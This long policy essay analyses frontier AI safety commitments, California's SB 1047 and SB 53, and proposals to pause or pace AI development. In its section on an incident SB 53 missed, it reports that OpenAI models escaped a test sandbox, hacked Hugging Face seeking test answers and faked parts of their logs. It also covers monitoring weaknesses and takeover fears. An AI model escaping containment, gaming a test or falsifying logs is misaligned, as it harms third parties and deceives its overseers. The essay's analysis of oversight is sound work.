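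The grey zone is a good argument against pausing automatically as soon as a company can't rule out a danger, but a weaker one against promising to pause once the evidence is clear. Karnofsky's answer to the idea of such a promise depends on how hard it is to write a good rule. The argument about unreachable goals seems right for security against states, but it doesn't apply to every unilateral promise. Anthropic, for example, decided to guarantee its existing safeguards.

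### Broken promises, excuses and political will

Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter had heard the same thing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times. Evan Hubinger, one of those employees, replied that he had only explained what the policy required as written. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy and then shares them. Another commenter believed people had made career decisions because of the promise, though Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples.

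The old policy contained an exception, and Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, so the company could make the change without breaking its written rules. But people had relied on what employees told them, and the change damaged their trust. This matters in practice because outsiders now have more reason to expect Anthropic to revise the Roadmap and Appendix A, which are also promises it can change.

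Another critic argued that Karnofsky's point about pressure undermined his own case. If staff feel pressed to understate a danger because admitting it would have serious consequences for the company, that is a reason to doubt that the company can govern itself. Reducing those consequences also leaves Anthropic free to release the dangerous model. Karnofsky replied that he had meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, which didn't imply a failure of governance. But ordinary pressure can still distort a judgement worth billions of dollars. Having an outside body make the judgement would have addressed his concern without removing the consequences.

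The same critic thought the grey zone should make companies more cautious, since a developer that can't measure a risk can't know that its model is safe. Karnofsky answered that strict commitments are not always less reckless. They disagree mainly about what happens after a pause. If competitors would take over, one company's caution may not make the world safer.

One commenter compared the old policy to nuclear deterrence. A country promises to retaliate so that nobody attacks, and the promise can be worthwhile even if carrying it out would help no one. The comparison seems flawed because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by Anthropic would give its competitors more customers and a better chance of leading. A promise to match careful competitors, as in Appendix A, gives them a better incentive, though only if they care about what Anthropic does.

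The critics have a stronger case on politics. Karnofsky treats the lack of political will as a given, but some commenters pointed out that it depends partly on what leading companies say. One wanted Dario Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. A defender of Anthropic listed its support for regulation, its funding of political groups that share that position and its opposition to a ban on state AI laws. Another critic replied that most of this concerned transparency and would not stop any company from building a dangerous model. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic about the collective problem, but conclude that the company's own reasoning implies it should push harder for strong rules.

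Williamson's test is hard to apply here, as it is when legislators block a reform themselves, because the party judging whether an alternative is feasible also affects whether it is. Anthropic can't make Congress act, but it has more influence than most people over what Congress considers feasible. When it says that regulation is unlikely, its own conduct is part of the reason.

### GovAI's three options

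Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's new policy with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when safeguards weren't ready, but the company believed this would have left it unable to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and then used the exception, but this would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Williams and Freund prefer the new policy, in which Anthropic dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures.

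They first reacted negatively, mainly because they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the exception had always made the promise conditional, so less had been lost than it seemed. They also thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it won't keep. They valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading company provided in a structured way, and the promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards.

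Most of this argument is persuasive, and it compares realistic alternatives as Demsetz recommended. However, the temptation to use the exception remains under the new policy, because a company that wants to release a dangerous model still has a reason to claim that the model adds little risk. The advantage of version 3.0 is that Anthropic has to put this claim in writing and get it approved by the board and the trust.

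The comparison also omits some possible combinations. Anthropic could have published the same Risk Reports and Roadmap alongside a narrower promise, such as delaying any release for 60 days if outside reviewers found the safeguards inadequate. Karnofsky rejects keeping the old promise beside the new documents because staff would have had two incompatible plans and the reports would have come under the old pressure. His objection is weaker against a short, fixed delay triggered by outsiders. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on safety and board approval for powerful models, neither of which depends on what competitors do. Dropping the old promise may have been better than keeping it, but Anthropic's replacement was not necessarily the best one available.

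Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open. In that case, Anthropic's revision could increase the risk from its competitors, the problem it was meant to address.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has included a clause about competitors since April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

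This is stricter than the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0 in one respect, because a competitor must have released a dangerous system. Anthropic's exception applied even if a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needs no exception for the stronger safeguards because it does not promise to adopt them alone.

OpenAI's clause lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10 and three companies each scored 8. If a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3, each of the three may drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that its change added little to the existing risk. The public announcement is therefore the most useful part of the clause, since it would at least give regulators a chance to respond before the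 others followed.

### A toy model of a lone pause

The argument that worse companies would take the lead depends on numbers that nobody knows, but a simple model with invented figures can show which ones matter. One careful company competes with several rivals, and the risk of catastrophe depends on who leads when AI becomes extremely powerful. If the careful company continues, it has a 60% chance of leading, and the risk if it leads is 4%. If it pauses to improve its safeguards, it has a 20% chance of leading, and the risk if it leads is 1%. If a rival leads, the risk is 6%.

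$$\text{Continue: } 0.6 \times 4\% + 0.4 \times 6\% = 4.8\%$$

$$\text{Pause: } 0.2 \times 1\% + 0.8 \times 6\% = 5.0\%$$

Pausing makes the careful company's own model four times safer but the world slightly less safe. This is Anthropic's argument in miniature.

Now suppose there is a probability $q$ that the pause alarms governments or embarrasses rivals enough to halve the rivals' risk, from 6% to 3%. The total risk after a pause is then

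$$0.2 \times 1\% + 0.8 \times (6\% - 3\% \times q) = 5.0\% - 2.4\% \times q$$

This is lower than 4.8% if $q$ is more than about 8%. So in this example, someone who thinks a pause has a one-in-ten chance of changing the rivals' behaviour that much should favour it. Karnofsky would reply that a pause could also make matters worse, by strengthening rivals or making later warnings less credible. If a pause might also raise the rivals' risk by half, to 9%, it is the better choice only if the probability of halving the risk is more than about 8 percentage points higher than the probability of raising it.

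The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. The table leaves out any effect of the pause on rivals' behaviour.

| Assumptions | Total risk if it continues | Total risk if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Rivals' risk is 5% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Rivals' risk is 10% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| A short pause leaves a 50% chance of leading, at 3% risk | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The first two rows support opposite decisions even though the rivals' risk differs by only one percentage point, because the break-even point of 5.5% lies between them. A company would struggle to judge its competitors' risk that precisely, and it has an interest in thinking badly of them. If every leading developer did this calculation with itself as the careful company, none of them would pause. The last row suggests that a short delay may be worthwhile even when a long one isn't, because it gives up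 less of the lead.

The model also leaves out who would be responsible for a catastrophe. By continuing, the careful company raises the probability that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 0.2% to 2.4%. One critic recalled that in the first version of the policy Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Someone who still holds that view might want the company to pause even if pausing raises the total risk a little.

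Anthropic began a limited pause on 30 November 2026, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Karnofsky had not expected any leading company to slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. He may still be right, because a company can stop releasing models to the public while still training them and using them internally. But the decision shows that a company can hold back alone to some extent, and it may provide some evidence about how competitors respond. A coordinated slowdown would avoid much of the problem, since the careful company would no longer have to give up its lead.

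### How the replacement has worked so far

The Roadmap has produced some results. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed a harder goal in October, three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. This supports Karnofsky's view that staff respond well to difficult but achievable goals. However, Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own success, and launching a research project doesn't by itself improve security.

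The AI research threshold has been harder to apply. Anthropic revised the definition in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and now counts a doubling in the rate of AI progress only if AI plausibly caused much of it. For example, if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

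Karnofsky says that crossing the nearest equivalent threshold under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. The new policy sets no automatic pause. Anthropic's announcement fits both his prediction that a company will be more candid about thresholds when candour has fewer drawbacks for it and the critics' prediction that crossing a threshold would have fewer consequences.

Outside reviews have given the clearest evidence on the Risk Reports. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers had seen some unpublished material, said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report in response. Anthropic had sought this review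 before its policy required one.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed lapses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company that had to pause whenever it admitted an unacceptable risk might have been less willing to publish these.

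METR assessed Anthropic's claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

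Readers of the public report did not have those examples, so they learned more from the review than from Anthropic's own account. But METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic's executives still decide whether to continue. METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low will also weaken as the models improve.

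## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

A legislature can make companies change what they do, whereas METR could only publish its opinion of Anthropic's risk report. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report some incidents, but it sets no limit on the risk they may take.

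### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It also covered models made by retraining one of these at a cost of more than $10 million, so a start-up that spent less than that adapting a large model would not have counted as its developer.

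SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which amounts to a marginal risk test.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check, and be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. A developer that published its weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

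The attorney general could sue for violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a repeat. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of similar developers. The standard was therefore partly relative, so a careless company would have had a better defense if similar developers were careless too.

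### The case for and against the bill

Meta warned that SB 1047 would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and thought they would duplicate federal efforts. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject the bill. They called its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

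No federal law imposed these duties, so the complaint about duplication was weak. The complaint about timing was stronger, and Anthropic (2024) partly shared it. In a letter to Newsom that August, the company said researchers were still working out how to reduce catastrophic risks, so detailed rules might require the wrong things. By then the legislature had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic wanted and rejected many others. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain.

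Anthropic saw the bill's main benefit as requiring every large developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies had no protocol, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. The bill also tied a company's liability to the quality of its protocol, which gave companies a reason to write good ones. But Anthropic worried that officials could use the audit rules and court orders to interfere before any harm had occurred. It also thought the incident reporting deadline was too short and the whistleblower protections too broad.

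The letter also compared the bill with its main alternative, federal law. Anthropic thought federal law might in theory be the best way to handle these risks, but it expected serious misuse within perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. That doubt was justified, since Claude Mythos showed unusual hacking ability in April 2026 and Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by December.

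### What Newsom offered instead

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

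Newsom mentioned several other efforts to manage the risks. The US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) was writing voluntary guidance on national security, which SB 1047 would already have required developers to consider. State agencies were studying how AI might threaten California's infrastructure, which could inform a later law but required nothing of developers. Newsom had also signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks, but these laws did not replace SB 1047's duties to prevent catastrophes.

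None of these efforts could have replaced SB 1047 in September 2024. Criticising the bill for leaving out small models was close to the nirvana fallacy, because the veto left large models uncovered too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* also argued against regulating models by their uses, on the grounds that nobody can enforce such limits once a dangerous system exists.

Newsom's best alternative to SB 1047 was his offer to work with the legislature on another bill. This was realistic, because his own signature was the main obstacle, and he signed SB 53 within a year. But SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If SB 1047 gave a false sense of security by ignoring small models, SB 53 does too. One defense of SB 53 is that a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the duties attached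 to it are light.

### How SB 53 differs

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited AI experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow this advice.

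Legislators weakened SB 53 again before the final vote. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, among other changes. The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text of *SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by GovBuddy.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
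|---|---|---|
| Safety document | Protocol that an outsider can check, written before training | Published framework that the company must follow |
| Limit on risk | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required, but companies must say how far outsiders took part in risk assessments |
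| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; includes failed controls that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

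SB 53 adds one useful duty for large developers, who must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although its 2024 letter had warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further than transparency, since the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But the company writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer.

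The whistleblower rules also have a gap. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a danger but has no responsibility for safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking and so may not cover reports of dangers that are legal.

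### The incident that SB 53 missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the internet, got out, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

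An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, and Mission Local reports that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. However, deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The state's reading is reasonable, but others are possible.

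Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and the bill's text mostly supports this. It required a report if a model acted without a user's request, or if important controls failed, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It had no exception for tests, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack raised that risk.

It is much harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. A shutdown switch helps only after someone notices the problem, and Hugging Face noticed first. A yearly audit might not have found a flaw that nobody knew about, but the auditor would have had a legal right to the documents needed to check OpenAI's compliance. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the hack, needed OpenAI's permission, could examine only 18 days of activity, and had to agree not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

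The public also learned of later break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models because the companies disclosed them. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

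### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. These additions are useful, particularly the office, since a state needs staff who can judge what companies submit. But New York dropped the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the part most like SB 1047.

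Illinois went further in July 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), its law requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, as SB 1047 would have done. In September Newsom signed two bills that set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them. The bills give California part of an audit system, but a register doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

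### Waiting for Congress, or being overruled by it

Many opponents of SB 1047 preferred federal law, which would spare companies from following different rules in each state. Representative Ro Khanna was still giving this reason for opposing the bill in 2026. But Congress may not pass a national rule, even if one would be better. People who make this argument often compare a real state bill with an ideal federal one, which is the error Demsetz warned about.

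In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, without comparable federal rules to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. If it had become law, SB 53 would probably have been unenforceable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has since contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

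A bipartisan draft from June 2026 was a more serious alternative because it paired a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development with required audits of the leading developers twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) explains. The draft might have addressed catastrophic risks better than SB 53 alone, but the gain over the Illinois law is smaller, and states would have lost the power to respond to an event like the Hugging Face hack. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

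SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the state may let companies follow federal reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Legislators therefore didn't have to choose permanently between a state law and a national one. As of December 2026, the state laws remained in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' gains in November's elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules.

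### Amodei's call for binding rules

Dario Amodei, who signed Anthropic's 2024 letter, called for much stronger regulation in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had supported transparency laws because the risks were still too unclear to write good rules for. He had learned this from the company's own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were left out. A law with the same flaws would be much harder to change than a company policy.

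He now thought the risks were clear enough that independent evaluators should test the most powerful models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also thought the government should be able to block a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead.

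The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 letter already said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. But the letter assumed the industry would have established best practices first, whereas the 2026 essay argues mainly from the danger. It is still hard to know what to require. Amodei proposes letting evaluators apply standards that can change, which seems better than writing the tests into law but requires competent, independent evaluators.

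Amodei also writes that transparency measures "felt like all that was possible". That is doubtful in California, where SB 1047 had passed both houses and needed only Newsom's signature. Anthropic had given the bill qualified support at best. A firmer endorsement might not have changed Newsom's mind, but Anthropic's caution was one reason a binding law was hard to pass.

### First step or substitute?

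Supporters of SB 53 call it a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that legislators who act early can entrench bad rules, but those who wait can leave people exposed. On this view, a transparency law helps by producing the evidence for a better one. The opposing view is that a weak law uses up the political will for a stronger one, since politicians can say they have dealt with the problem.

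A simple calculation shows what each side needs to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a binding law would prevent 10 units of harm a year and a transparency law 2. Legislators care about the next ten years, and no binding law can start for three. If they hold out for one and have a 50% chance of getting it, they can expect to prevent 0.5 × 10 × 7, or 35 units. If they pass the transparency law now, and $p$ is the chance that a binding law replaces it after three years, the expected figure is

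$$2 \times 10 + p \times (10 - 2) \times 7 = 20 + 56p$$

This is more than 35 if $p$ is above about 27%, so the weak law can be worth passing even if it cuts the chance of a strong one almost in half. But if the weak law prevents only 0.5 units a year, perhaps because few dangerous incidents meet its reporting threshold, $p$ has to be above 45%.

Events since 2025 count against the strongest version of the substitution claim. Illinois required audits less than a year after SB 53 became law, and California passed its auditor bills. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want SB 53 strengthened. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill she introduced on 7 December 2026 to do this. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of incidents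 like the summer's within 24 hours, and let the state issue emergency orders.

It is less clear that SB 53 caused any of this. The Hugging Face hack and the abilities of Claude Mythos created much of the demand for stronger rules, and the public learned about both from companies' own announcements, so the same demand might have arisen if California had passed nothing. SB 53 did give legislators definitions and a reporting office to build on, and its failure to cover the hack exposed a specific gap for them to close.

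Some evidence also points to false reassurance. When Mission Local asked about the gaps in California's law, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53, but added that the state had designed the law to be updated.

The comparison with SB 1047 is a guess because the bill never took effect. It might have led to useful audits two years earlier, or to years of litigation over what counts as an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed both bills by large majorities, so the veto is better evidence of one governor's views than of how much regulation California would accept. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to sign Bauer-Kahan's bill if it passes.

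## Pausing or pacing AI development

A state can regulate the companies within its jurisdiction, but slowing AI as a whole would require most of the world's leading developers to take part. People often call any plan for this a "pause", although the plans differ in who would stop, what they would stop doing, for how long, and how anyone would verify that they had stopped. The table lists the main options, including carrying on as before.

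| Option | Who slows down | What stops | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued racing | Nobody, except by choice | Nothing | – | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Treaty | Every country | Frontier training, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms | No fixed end | Governments, by monitoring computing facilities |
| Conditional pause | Companies covered by a law or agreement | Training or release of a model that fails a safety test | Until it passes | A regulator or outside testers |
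| Pacing | Companies at or near the frontier | The fastest kinds of progress | Weeks or months per model | Evaluators working inside the companies |

The last two overlap, since a pacing law can also block a model that fails a test. A company pausing alone is a different case, because its rivals can carry on.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded an AI company the same year, but no leading developer stopped.

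Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of pausing AI development "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 could not seriously deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about alignment research, but governments could have used a pause to work out how to verify a slowdown. That work doesn't require a powerful model, and employees of AI companies were still asking for verification tools three years later.

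Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want much more than a six-month pause. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help do this safely.

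They propose this because they think superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. If so, a careful company is hardly safer than a careless one, and a rule fails if it lets any developer continue.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's two essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who opposed a pause in July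 could reasonably support that.

By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the incident that California's law failed to cover. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk.

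He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the outline's five principles and the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The table compares them.

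| What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Lets outsiders review its work, but not block it |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Has begun working with them |
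| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one (Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days) | Waits 14 days |
| No training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities | Has delayed training its next model from November to at least January, and paused general release of new frontier models |

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems during the delay. These steps require sacrifices, but Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

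### How much a waiting period would slow progress

The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure on AI companies from investors who want new models. How much the gap matters depends on how fast AI can build AI. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait between models makes the cycle 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. Now suppose AI has cut the work to 10 days. With the waits, the cycle takes 24 or 100 days. However fast the work becomes, a company can't build more than about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day one. A fixed wait therefore slows development fairly little when progress is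 slow and most when progress is extremely fast.

The real effect would be smaller. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, older models can keep working on their successors, and the new model can do safety research, some of which may also make later models more capable. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and so trigger the wait.

### When a small improvement buys almost nothing

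Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's proposed law but calls even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". People who expect disaster often go further and question whether comparing partial measures is worthwhile. If humanity's chances are very poor, a modest improvement may hardly change them.

A simple curve shows why this objection is serious. Let $p$ be the chance that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, and let $x$ summarise how favourable the situation is, including the quality of alignment methods, the care developers take and the time they have:

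$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A law that improves $x$ by one unit raises $p$ from 0.7% to 1.8% if $x$ starts at −5, but from 38% to 62% if it starts at −0.5. The law is therefore worth about 20 times as much to someone using the second starting value as to someone using the first.

Accounting for the chance of passing can reverse the ranking of two proposals. Suppose a pacing law has an 80% chance of passing and would add one unit to the chance of survival, while a treaty has a 5% chance and would add six. The table gives the expected gain from campaigning for each.

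| Chance of survival at the start | Pacing law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% ($x = -5$) | 0.9 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| 38% ($x = -0.5$) | 19.6 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |

The pessimist should campaign for the treaty and the optimist for the pacing law, even though they agree about what each policy would do and how likely it is to pass. With these numbers, the two proposals are equally good for someone who starts at about 4%. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban probably comes from different starting estimates, and more detail about either policy won't settle it.

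Small measures can still be valuable to a pessimist. An extra 1.1 percentage points in the chance of survival saves about 90 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. Small steps also gain value as they accumulate. Starting from −5 on the curve, five of them raise the chance of survival to 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27% and finally 50%, so the fifth adds 20 times as much as the first. A pessimist should therefore care a great deal about whether a pacing law would lead to further steps.

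The pacing law might instead reduce demand for a treaty. Suppose that passing the law cuts the treaty's chance from 5% to 2%, and that the treaty would replace the law if both passed. The pessimist's estimate of the overall chance of survival then falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, while the optimist's still rises from 41% to 63%. False reassurance is therefore a much greater danger for people who think the situation is desperate.

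All of this assumes that a policy adds the same number of units wherever it starts, and nobody can measure $x$. The curve can help explain a disagreement, but we can't use it to determine who is right.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

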